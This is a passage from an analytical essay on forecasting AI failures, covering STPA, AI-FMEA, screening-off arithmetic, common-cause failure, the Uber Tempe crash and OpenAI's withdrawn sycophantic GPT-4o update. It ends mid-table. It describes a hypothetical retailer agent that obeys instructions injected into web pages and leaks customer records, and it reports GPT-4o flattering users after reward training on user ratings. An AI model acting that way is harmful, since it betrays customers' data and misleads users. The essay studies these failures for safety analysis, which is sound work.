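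This forecast could be compared with the actual number of leaks. But it depends on the two rates staying constant, and once attackers learned that the agent obeyed their pages, they would presumably plant many more. It also covers only the causes that someone thought to include in the tree. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, makes a similar complaint about fault trees and standard probabilistic risk assessment, the method nuclear engineers use to estimate the likelihood of accidents. She writes that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and that their assumptions about the causes of accidents are no longer complete.

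### A version of FMEA for AI

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, try to repair FMEA instead of replacing it. Their AI-FMEA sorts failures into four levels. The first covers technical components, such as a model that gives a wrong answer. The second covers failures in an agent's loop of perceiving, planning and acting, such as skipping a check or retrying endlessly. The third covers conduct that exceeds what the agent is allowed to do, and the fourth covers networks of agents and their governance. For each kind of failure, a table lists typical causes, signs that could reveal it and controls that could limit it.

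Two of the entries fit the retailer closely. The entry on unsafe actions includes excess permissions and ambiguous operating procedures among the causes, and its controls include giving the agent only the access it needs and having a separate program approve its actions. The entry on hostile environments covers threats including injected instructions, and its controls include isolating the agent and attacking it in tests.

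Pan and colleagues also include organisational causes. They write that unclear escalation paths, weak change control and people's tendency to trust automation affect whether an organisation detects and contains technical failures. The retailer's unanswered ticket is an example of an unclear escalation path. They also consider failures between components. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current and a technician follows it, although no single component appears to have failed.

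AI-FMEA therefore covers much of what Leveson designed STPA to cover. The remaining difference is how analysts find their entries. In STPA, they go through every control action, including those of managers, while a table of known failures helps most with dangers that resemble past ones. An analyst using the AI-FMEA table might well think of the outdated address, since the table lists stale memory, but would have less prompting to ask what management knew at launch.

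### What analysts have found in AI systems

Rismani and colleagues were among the first to try STPA on several kinds of AI. They studied a linear regression model in the Netherlands that predicts sepsis in premature infants, a Canadian system that learns how much insulin to give people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the steps could be applied to AI but needed adapting, because models can be opaque and because people disagree about which outputs are harmful but not about whether plane crashes are. Their guideline, called PHASE, extends the analysis to how a company develops its system. In their view, this helps analysts notice small problems that add up to a hazard and trace each harm to someone able to prevent it. Their evidence is their own experience with three cases, which shows that people can apply the method to AI but not how much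 harm it prevents.

Mylius applied STPA to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, in the case of an agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's secrets. Mylius started from a published argument about how the company could keep such an agent safe, and used STPA to look for ways the safeguards could fail. Some involved people rather than the agent, such as staff who are slow to shut it down. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. This is plausible, though a stronger test would have a second team analyze the same system without STPA. AI companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops and expert forecasts as ways to identify hazards, but describe no systematic method.

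Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used the method in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* to study how people might lose control of AI systems. They went through the parts of a control loop, including the controller's decision rules, its process model and the sensors that supply its feedback, and wrote prompts about how AI could make each part fail. They stress that a hierarchy of controls can produce risk even when every component behaves as intended. Their study covers a simple loop in a system already in operation. It does not fully address groups of agents or systems that modify their own training, and it leaves aside whether anyone should deploy a more capable system.

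In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute reduced 100 cases of harm or near harm from the AI Incident Database to 7 kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and property damage, often because a moving machine came too close to something. In other cases, people lost freedom or income after a system led to a penalty or withheld a benefit. None of the losses or hazards was unique to AI, but some of the unsafe control actions behind them were.

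They then applied CAST to the American health algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs because it used past costs to measure illness. The algorithm automatically enrolled patients above the 97th percentile of risk in a special care programme and referred those above the 55th for evaluation. According to Walsh and Schulker, the engineers chose costs partly because they had no better measure and knew little about the medical and social context. Administrators approved the model without being able to see how it worked, and doctors trusted it or shared its bias. None of the three groups received feedback on how well the model worked in use.

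The recommendations address both kinds of cause. Predicting something closer to illness, such as the number of active chronic conditions, would correct the proximate fault. Publishing the results of the algorithm's decisions would let people notice the next fault sooner. CAST explains the failure more fully than testing the model alone could, but missing feedback may be just as common in health systems whose algorithms work well.

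### Whether the results forecast failures

The best evidence that STPA can anticipate real events comes from nuclear power. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, tried several methods on a reactor's high-pressure coolant injection system, which uses a steam-driven turbine to pump water into the reactor in an emergency. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides on STPA, describes the trial as a blind study of which methods could identify an accident. The STPA analysis identified the problem. It listed an unsafe command to open the turbine's steam valve further when the turbine was already running too fast, and gave as a possible cause a start signal that reached the controller too early.

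This is more persuasive than an explanation written after an accident, because the analysts could not use knowledge of the outcome. But a trial with one event can only give a recall of 0% or 100%, and finding that event does not show how many of the other dangers on the list were real. EPRI also concluded from its research that no single existing method could deal with all the hazards of digital control systems. Engineers have since combined STPA with fault trees in a method called HAZCADS.

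*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) reports a larger exercise with 59 staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In one seminar, participants worked alone on a real control system. In later workshops, the organisers randomly assigned them to groups of two to eight people, who analysed two more real systems. Each system had flaws that its designers and reviewers had overlooked and that had led to at least one real event. Nobody told the participants this before they submitted their analyses. All the groups found real flaws, and those with about four or more members gave the most consistent results.

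Thomas concludes that STPA provided the insights needed to prevent the events. The exercise shows that beginners with an expert's help can find flaws that professionals missed, but it is weaker evidence that STPA was the reason. The organisers randomly assigned people to groups, but every group used STPA, so there was no comparison with FMEA. The original teams had by definition missed these flaws, and a fresh team using another method might have found some of them too. Since every system was known to have failed, the exercise also could not show how often the same analysis would wrongly find flaws in a sound system. Thomas, who helped develop STPA, ran the project with NRC staff. He cites a 2013 EPRI report as independent evidence that STPA can be more effective than FMEA and fault trees for hazards with systemic causes.

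Most other comparisons count what each method finds. At the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland, analysts applied STPA to a backup cooling system and found every hazard scenario that earlier teams had identified with several methods, including FMEA. When Japan's space agency applied STPA to an unmanned spacecraft, it found everything in its existing fault tree, plus further hazards. Two people spent three months applying STPA to an American missile defence system that had already undergone standard hazard analysis. They found so many flaws that managers delayed deployment by six months to fix them.

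A longer list of hazards can be very useful to someone deciding whether to deploy, as the missile case shows, but it does not predict which hazards will cause an incident. Suppose analysts list 60 loss scenarios for the retailer's agent and one of them happens within a year. The list has perfect recall because it included the only failure that occurred, but its precision is less than 2%. Mylius reports that two Google engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to find defects, and that fixing these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. To judge how well STPA predicts incidents, we would also need to know how many of the defects they found had never caused any trouble.

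Like the theory behind it, STPA omits probabilities by design, so analysts don't have to invent numbers like the occurrence score in FMEA. The NRC staff saw STPA and probabilistic risk assessment as complementary. Assessors usually ask what can go wrong, how bad it would be and how likely it is. STPA mainly helps with the first question, although Thomas notes that a newly found design flaw can also change an estimate of likelihood. To turn a list of what can go wrong into failure rates, someone has to record how often the system is used as well as how often it fails. Pan and colleagues decline to calculate failure rates from AI incident reports because the reports seldom include the number of uses.

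Companies that launch agents with the same design should get much the same list of scenarios, so the list alone cannot rank the companies by risk. They may differ in how many of those scenarios they have left without a safeguard. Researchers could count the unguarded scenarios at each company and compare the counts with later incidents. The same analysts would have to draw up the list for every company, because a team that works for a month will find more unguarded scenarios than one that works for a day, even if the agent it studies is safer.

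## When a distant cause predicts better than a near one

An unguarded loss scenario is a flaw in the system itself. Hurried testing lets records leak by leaving such flaws in place, so an analyst who could list every flaw in the retailer's agent would probably not also need to know how managers run the company.

### Screening off

Let O be the condition of the organisation, C the flaws in its system's components, and F whether the system fails. If O affects F only through C, they form the chain O → C → F, and someone who knows C exactly learns nothing more about F from O. Statisticians say that C screens off O from F. For example, if a driver already knows that her battery is dead, learning that the battery factory was careless doesn't help her predict whether the car will start.

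Information theory makes this precise. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average amount, in bits, by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. What O and C together reveal about F can be added up in either order:

I(O;F) + I(C;F | O) = I(C;F) + I(O;F | C)

The bar means "for someone who already knows". Screening off makes the last term zero, and mutual information is never negative, so I(O;F) is at most I(C;F), a result called the data-processing inequality. Under these assumptions, a distant cause cannot predict better than the near one it works through.

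But forecasters do not know the near cause, C. They have a test result, T, which contains errors. Neither I(O;F) nor I(T;F) can exceed I(C;F), but either can be the larger of the two. If the test is inaccurate enough, the organisational measure, O, predicts failure, F, better than the test does.

A distant cause can also predict better when the organisation affects failure in ways other than by causing the flaw. Two retailers might launch agents with the same flaw, but one reads its logs every hour and turns off outgoing email at the first suspicious page, while the other learns of the problem from a customer. Managers may also give an agent work that nobody designed it for, and it may fail without any flaw that a tester would recognise. Finally, one bad condition may cause many flaws at once, most of which nobody tests for.

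### A worked example

Suppose that 10,000 organisations each deploy one AI system. Half of the organisations are weak, meaning that they develop and check their systems badly, and half are strong. A serious flaw is present in 30% of the weak organisations' systems and 5% of the strong ones'. A flawed system fails with probability 0.40 and a sound one with probability 0.01, whoever built it. The risk of failure is then:

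weak: 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 12.7%

strong: 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 2.95%

A system from a weak organisation is 4.3 times as likely to fail.

Now suppose that a forecaster has a test for the flaw instead. The test has a sensitivity of 90%, so it detects 90% of flawed systems, and a specificity of 90%, so it passes 90% of sound ones. There are 1,750 flawed systems (1,500 in weak organisations and 250 in strong ones) and 8,250 sound ones. The test flags 1,575 flawed systems and 825 sound ones, and the risk among these 2,400 is:

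(1,575 × 0.40 + 825 × 0.01) / 2,400 = 26.6%

The same calculation for the 7,600 systems that pass gives 1.9%. The ratio between the two results is 14, so this test predicts failures much better than the organisational rating does.

If the test's sensitivity is only 30%, it flags 525 flawed systems and the same 825 sound ones. The risk is 16.2% among flagged systems and 6.5% among the rest. The ratio falls to 2.5, and the organisational rating now separates the systems better than the test does.

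| What the forecaster knows | Risk after a bad sign | Risk after a good sign | Ratio | Information about failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw itself | 40% | 1% | 40 | 0.159 bits |
| Test with 90% sensitivity | 26.6% | 1.9% | 14 | 0.092 bits |
| Organisational rating | 12.7% | 2.95% | 4.3 | 0.025 bits |
| Test with 30% sensitivity | 16.2% | 6.5% | 2.5 | 0.009 bits |

The rating is also useful alongside the poor test. Among systems that pass it, weak organisations have 1,050 flawed systems and 3,150 sound ones, which gives a risk of 10.8%. Strong organisations have 175 flawed and 4,275 sound, which gives a risk of 2.5%. A system from a strong organisation that fails the poor test has a risk of 6.3%, still lower than the 10.8% for a system from a weak organisation that passes. The rating adds less to the better test, where the risk after a pass is 2.8% in a weak organisation and 1.2% in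 a strong one.

A ratio of risks can mislead, however, because the two predictors flag different numbers of systems. The poor test flags 1,350 systems, of which about 218 will fail. If a regulator instead stopped 1,350 systems at random from weak organisations, it would catch only about 171 failures. But if the regulator could stop 5,000 systems, stopping every system from a weak organisation would catch 635 failures, while stopping the 1,350 flagged systems and another 3,650 at random would catch about 456. The rating catches more failures than the test once the regulator stops more than about 21% of all systems. If the regulator could stop only 1,350 systems but used both predictors, it could catch about 243 failures, more than with either alone.

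The example also assumes that someone can tell weak organisations from strong ones without error, which favours the rating. If the rating is right only 80% of the time for each kind of organisation, the risks become 10.75% and 4.9%, a ratio of 2.2, and the rating predicts less well than the poor test. The example also assumes that the test makes the same errors in both kinds of organisation. A weak organisation that runs its own tests carelessly would miss more flaws, and a pass from it would be even less informative. The sensitivity of real tests of AI models has to be measured.

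### Shared causes and common-cause failure

The example involved only one kind of serious flaw. Suppose there are ten, each present in 10% of weak organisations' systems and 2% of strong ones', and that the flaws occur independently within each group. Then 65% of the weak organisations' systems and 18% of the strong ones' will have at least one flaw. A perfect test for one kind of flaw hardly helps, because the figures are still 61% and 17% among systems that pass it. The organisational rating is informative about all ten. Reason made the same point about poor training.

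Shared causes do further damage when a system relies on backups. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one cause disables several components together. The simplest way to calculate its effect is the beta-factor model, which, according to the textbook *Risk Assessment*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 suggests. Let Q be the probability that a component fails, and β the fraction of its failures that come from a cause that disables all the similar components too. For two components, the probability that both fail is about:

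βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

Suppose the retailer installs two filters, each of which misses 1 malicious page in 100. If they fail independently, both will miss the same page about once in every 10,000 malicious pages. But if one hurried team built both filters from the same examples, they may share a tenth of their misses (β = 0.1), and both would then miss about 11 in 10,000. For the four defences in the Swiss cheese calculation, a β of only 0.02 raises the rate of joint failure from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 5,000.

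Testing each filter separately measures Q but not β. To estimate β, someone has to run both filters on the same pages or ask what the filters share, such as a team, training data or a deadline. Such organisational facts are therefore useful even to someone with excellent test results for every component.

Nuclear engineers have tried to measure how often different causes spread in this way. Their measure is related to the beta factor but counts failure events instead of failed components. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, report estimates based on American plants from 2006 to 2020. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, they estimate that 1.07% of failure events involve both pumps of a pair. The figure is 3.47% for environmental causes, such as debris or extreme temperatures, 1.94%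 for human causes, which include poor maintenance and inadequate procedures, and 1.52% for design causes. For these pumps, a human cause is more likely than the average cause to disable the backup too, but less likely than an environmental one. Across all component types, however, the starting estimates for human causes were up to 25% lower than the general ones, while those for environmental causes were two to three times higher.

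The human share may be too low because of how analysts record causes. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) notes that the database allows only one cause per event, usually the proximate one. In one illustration, maintenance staff fail to seal a pump's control cabinet, and the pump fails when steam from a leak makes the room humid. Because humidity is the proximate cause, an analyst could file the event under environment, and the maintenance error would not be counted.

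Common-cause events have also become rare. Ma and colleagues report that they fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. The decline is good for the plants, but it leaves less data for the estimates. Wishart and colleagues would treat about a quarter of the cause-specific estimates as undetermined because they are so uncertain, and suggest asking experts for a value where a model still needs one.

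### Putting management into the numbers

A standard probabilistic risk assessment starts with component failures and operator errors and works forward to an accident. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, extended the chain backwards in *Organizational Aspects of Engineering System Safety* (1990) by linking the failure probabilities of components to features of the organisation responsible for them. Her method has the same form as the worked example. Analysts estimate how often an organisation makes a certain kind of error, how much that error weakens a component, and how likely the weakened component is to cause an accident. They can then change the error rate, for instance by assuming a better design review, and recalculate the risk of an accident.

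Paté-Cornell's main case was the steel-framed offshore oil platform. Engineers had usually assumed that builders follow the design and that the design meets the standards, so a platform fails mainly when a wave or another load exceeds what it was designed for. *Management Errors and System Reliability* (Paté-Cornell and Bea, 1992) added errors made during design, construction and operation, and found that extreme loads then accounted for only about 5% of the probability of failure. Improving the design review was a cheaper way than reinforcing the structure to make a platform safer. Paté-Cornell's earlier paper estimated the difference in cost at about a hundredfold for the same gain, though it described its estimates of such benefits as coarse.

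This is a strong argument about prevention but weaker evidence that organisational measures predict which platforms fail, because the study calculated failure probabilities from a model and did not compare well-run platforms with badly run ones. Paté-Cornell also worked backwards along the chain to explain an accident. *Learning from the Piper Alpha accident* starts from the 1988 fire that killed 167 people on a North Sea platform, identifies the decisions that contributed to it, and traces most of them to the organisation's structure, procedures and culture.

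Her study of the space shuttle came closer to a forecast. After the Challenger disaster, NASA funded her to study part of the shuttle, and she chose the tiles that protected it from heat on re-entry. She and her student Paul Fischbeck divided the shuttle's surface into zones. *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* describes the four probabilities they used for each zone: that a tile comes off because debris hits it or its bond is poor, that neighbouring tiles then come off too, that heat burns through the exposed skin, and that the burn disables a critical system underneath.

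*On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (Paté-Cornell, 2004) reports that the tiles caused a risk of losing the shuttle of about 1 in 1,000 per flight, roughly 10% of the total risk. About 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the tile risk. Paté-Cornell attributed most of this risk to possible human error, often the result of management decisions. Tile technicians earned less than other technicians, so experienced workers left. Those who stayed were under pressure to finish quickly, and at least one had spat into the glue to make it set faster, which could weaken the bond.

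Poorly bonded tiles could pass NASA's pull test and still come off in flight. When a component test misses flaws like this, it helps to ask how people did the work. But much of the 1 in 1,000 estimate came from observations of the tiles themselves, including maps of debris damage from the first 33 flights and the discovery of some badly bonded tiles during maintenance. Organisational facts, such as wages and deadlines, explained where weak bonds came from and how to prevent them.

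A later dispute over the estimate also concerned which observations to use. NASA thought the estimate was too high, and a contractor recalculated it from the number of tiles lost in flight. Only one tile had been lost in 68 flights, which gave a risk of 1 in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, the estimate rose back to about 1 in 1,000. Paté-Cornell argues that weak bonds were the better warning sign because there were enough of them to count before a tile was lost.

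NASA raised the technicians' pay and used her map of critical tiles to decide which to inspect first. But it did not develop an effective way to test the bonds without damaging them, or give astronauts a way to repair the heat shield in orbit. In February 2003, the shuttle Columbia was lost after debris had struck its left wing at take-off. Her report had warned about falling insulation, but she had mostly not studied the reinforced panels on the wing's edge, which the debris seems to have hit first. She told Ruvinsky (2003), in *Stanford scholar looks at risk and reality*, that her study was a risk analysis, not a prediction. One accident could not have confirmed a figure of 1 in 1,000.

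Some numbers in these models depend on assumptions that are hard to check. Paté-Cornell later modelled deaths under anaesthesia, including how limits on working hours might reduce the risk from tired anaesthetists. She estimated that a breathing tube became disconnected in about 7 of every 10,000 operations, based on 80 anonymous reports from Australian anaesthetists and an assumed reporting rate of 10%. If anaesthetists had reported 20% of disconnections, the true rate would have been half her estimate.

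### The objection that the links are guesses

The links between management and component failures are harder still to measure. Few organisations record how often their staff cut corners, let alone how many flaws result, so analysts ask experts. George Apostolakis, an MIT engineer who defends probabilistic risk assessment, conceded much of this objection in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003). He wrote that it is easy to blame an accident on a bad safety culture afterwards, but hard to find indicators that could predict one. He doubted that risk models would include culture's effect on crews for a very long time, if ever. He also praised analysts for not rushing to give software failure rates based on dubious assumptions.

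He responds to the more general complaint about expert judgement by arguing that serious accidents are too rare for analysts to rely on counting them. The uncertainty exists whether or not they put numbers on it, he argues, and decisions are better when they state it and let independent experts review their work. He cites an early study of the shuttle that put the risk of losing the vehicle between 1 in 230 and 1 in 76 per flight, with 90% confidence. By 2003 there had been two losses in 113 flights, or about 1 in 57, which is slightly above the range but the right order of magnitude. Some older studies had put the risk as low as 1 in 100,000. He adds that such results should inform decisions but never be their sole basis.

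This is a fair defence of using judgement when there is nothing better, but it does not show that the experts' numbers are accurate enough to rank one kind of predictor above another. In the worked example, suppose the share of weak organisations' systems with a serious flaw is 15%, not the 30% an expert estimated. The risk at a weak organisation falls to 6.85%, and the ratio between weak and strong organisations from 4.3 to 2.3. The poor test now separates systems with a 10.75% risk from those with a 4.1% risk, a ratio of 2.6, so it is the better predictor by that measure. Reviewers could easily find either 15% or 30% plausible, and they would need counts from real organisations to know which was right.

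## How causes are assigned after an AI failure

Counts of the causes of failures in real organisations usually begin with investigations. Someone gathers evidence about a failure and decides what caused it, and researchers later sort and count the causes of many failures. Two well-documented cases show how much judgement an investigation takes. In both, people had much of the evidence before the failure, so we can also ask whether it would have changed their decision.

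### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates such crashes, used the car's own data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

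The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for the car to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her, first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only by tracking that pedestrian's movement, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

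Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres, so they had programmed the car to wait one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the crash, not merely reduce the impact. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Assuming perfect sensors, its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

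That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time.

Investigators also looked at how Uber ran its tests. The testing group had no safety division, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience in safety. About five months before the crash, the group had cut the operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

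The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed three contributing factors at Uber: poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB thus put a proximate cause first in its formal finding, although its investigation concentrated on safety culture.

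Investigators had much firmer evidence for the proximate causes than for the systemic ones. Police measured how quickly the car could stop on that road. Uber reran the encounter with newer software, which recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Nobody could run a similar test of whether a better safety culture would have prevented the crash. The NTSB inferred the culture's influence from practices such as the unwatched recordings, but it also pointed to some practices that played no part in the crash. For example, Uber had never given the operator the drug tests that its own policy required. This is reasonable evidence that the company ignored its own rules, but it does not help to explain Herzberg's death, because investigators found no sign that drugs had impaired the operator.

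The deployment decision was to test at night on public roads with one operator and without Volvo's emergency braking. Uber already had the following information:

| Known before the crash | Would it have changed the decision? |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians cross away from crosswalks, and Uber had not designed the software to expect this | Probably not, because Uber relied on the operator to catch such errors |
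| The car delayed emergency braking, and Volvo's system was off | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in 11 months | Possibly, because it showed that operators were an unreliable safeguard |
| This operator had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, with no reprimands and one bonus | No, because it was reassuring |
| The group had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan | Probably not, because managers had accepted this arrangement |

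The crash record gave little warning either. In the previous year and a half, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while in automated mode, but in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car.

The phone violations were the best warning. Uber usually checked recordings only after someone reported a possible violation, so the true number was presumably higher than 18. About 23 minutes before the crash, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same street. A system that monitored her gaze, like the one Uber installed after the crash, would probably have caught this. The most useful thing to measure was therefore a component, the human operator, and the organisation's fault was that it seldom measured it.

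### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI adjusted the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

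A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the problem to training. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

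The tests before launch mostly looked good. Automated evaluations of the model's behaviour showed no serious problems. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares how a small group of users responds to the new version and the old one, and the users seemed to like the update. This result should have given little reassurance, because the test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for earning good ratings. A model that had learned to please people too much would probably do well on such a test.

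OpenAI had four relevant pieces of information before the launch:

- It knew about the new reward signal, but the change had looked like an improvement.
- Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had added a test for it to the launch process.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back for this reason and decided against it.
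- Users in the A/B test liked the update, and this decided the matter.

A sycophancy score might have changed the decision, but this is uncertain because the evaluations that could block a launch at the time dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and it might have treated a bad sycophancy score the same way. It has since said that such problems can block a launch. How much a component test helps can therefore depend on an organisation's rules about who has to act on the result.

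OpenAI now says that the launch was the wrong decision and that it should have paid more attention to the testers. That may be good advice, but we can't tell from one case how well testers' unease predicts trouble. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it does not describe in its account how testers felt about the others. If some testers feel uneasy before every launch, their unease will precede every failure but won't help predict which launches will fail.

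### Taxonomies of causes

Few AI failures are investigated as thoroughly as the one in Tempe. For most, researchers have to infer the cause from news stories. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes how annotators can do this for the AI Incident Database. An annotator first labels what the system was for, such as translation, which is nearly always clear from the stories. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose to see which technologies they used. From earlier incidents with the same purpose and technology, the annotator identifies likely technical causes, such as concept drift, in which the world changes after a model has learned to predict it. Experts add their own knowledge, and the annotator marks each label as "known" or "potential".

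In the first 41 incidents, annotators found an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident. About half of all their labels were only "potential". The share is presumably higher for causes, because the total includes labels for a system's purpose, which are easy to get right. Annotators can also repeat each other's mistakes. If one wrongly blames concept drift for a bad translation, the next annotator with a translation case will find a precedent. And because every cause in the taxonomy is technical, a count based on it cannot show that organisations are at fault. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge that safe design also depends on organisational processes, and planned to add other perspectives later.

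Ezell and colleagues proposed a framework for AI agents in 2025 that covers more of the chain. It has three kinds of cause:

- System factors are part of the agent itself. They include its training data and learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to everything else.
- Contextual factors are the conditions in which the agent works, including its task, its tools and the information it receives.
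- Cognitive errors are the closest to the harm. The agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out an action badly. The term describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply that it thinks as people do.

In the furniture retailer's case, the missing input check is a system factor. The planted text and the agent's excessive access to records and email are contextual factors, and treating the text as an instruction is a cognitive error. The early launch date and the unanswered ticket do not clearly fit any category. Ezell and colleagues cite an aviation scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, in which two of the four levels are organisational influences and unsafe supervision, but they give neither its own category. They class the GPT-4o case as a system factor because of the changes in training. That classification leaves out OpenAI's decision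 to launch despite its testers' doubts.

### A count of missing governance

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) looked for organisational failings instead. They began with the 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the governance of systems in use. Removing scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases of little relevance left 480 incidents. They then used software to search the reports and other data on each incident for signs of good governance. Words such as "recall" or "shutdown" counted as evidence that a company had withdrawn its system, and words about responsibility or investigations counted as evidence of accountability structures. Each sign stood for a provision of the EU AI Act, the EU's data-protection law (the GDPR) or a voluntary framework from the US National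 Institute of Standards and Technology.

They conclude that more than 93% of the incidents lacked basic governance that should have existed beforehand, namely monitoring, response plans, accountability structures and communication protocols. Their table gives slightly lower figures for these four, between 90.6% and 92.7%. The average reaches 93.3% only if it also includes the rows for data-protection impact assessments, which were absent in 99.6% of incidents, and for detection, since outsiders discovered 95% of the incidents.

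More seriously, "absent" usually means that the reports did not mention the safeguard. A journalist writing about a biased hiring tool has little reason to describe the company's response plan, and companies rarely publish their data-protection assessments. Mumtaz and colleagues have a separate category for insufficient evidence, but they do not seem to use it in their main figures. They class 77.1% of incidents as failing the AI Act's monitoring rule, yet report that 90.6% had no continuous monitoring. The larger figure appears to include the incidents with insufficient evidence. They also judge that the GDPR applied to only 219 of the 480 incidents. But the 0.4% with a data-protection assessment equals two of all 480 incidents, so the other 99.6% seems to include many systems that did not need an assessment under that law.

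The study also measures many incidents against a law that did not exist when they happened, since the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. When reports written after the harm don't mention repairs, the study infers that the company had no response plan. But a company might have had a plan that failed, or have improvised a good repair without one.

In the study, 87.5% of the 24 incidents that companies discovered through their own monitoring showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders discovered. Much of this gap results from how compliance was measured, which depended partly on how the incident came to light. Mumtaz and colleagues add that the group of 24 is small and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways too. Both groups also consist entirely of failures, so even a real difference in compliance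 would not show that monitoring makes failure less likely.

### A count of failures between components

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, had better evidence about what went wrong inside the systems. They collected 150 incidents in systems with at least two AI components, 97 from the public records of open-source projects and 53 from companies. Every incident had a documented root cause analysis. Two researchers independently coded where each failure began, looking for the boundary between components, and then grouped the results into 23 kinds of failure in five categories:

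| Category | What goes wrong | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The system finds the wrong documents | 25.3% |
| Generation | The model writes a bad answer | 20.7% |
| Tools | An outside program is slow, changed or misused | 19.3% |
| Orchestration | The steps run in a loop or get stuck | 18.7% |
| Integration | Data changes or breaks between components | 16.0% |

At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt a search index with a new model for comparing texts, but the part that processed users' questions still used the old one. The search began to return irrelevant documents, and the system wrote fluent answers from them for nine days, until a user complained. Paul and Nandy count this as a retrieval failure. Another analyst could blame poor change control, because apparently nobody checked that the two parts still matched, or poor monitoring, because nobody noticed the worse answers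 sooner. About half of the 150 incidents were silent like this one, and these took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

Paul and Nandy conclude that systems with several AI components fail in ways that the individual components do not. This is probably true, but their method could hardly have produced a different result. They included only such systems and organised the failures by boundary. They left out most failures with external causes, such as cloud outages, and ruled organisational problems, such as too few staff on call, out of scope. They cite other studies that used different samples and categories and found different leading causes. One examined 156 serious incidents in services that run AI models and traced 60% to the software that runs the model. Another examined 705 failures reported by users of open models and traced 45.7% to the surrounding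 environment and infrastructure.

The leak at the furniture retailer would look different in each of the four schemes:

| Scheme | Likely label for the leak | Place for the rushed launch |
|---|---|---|
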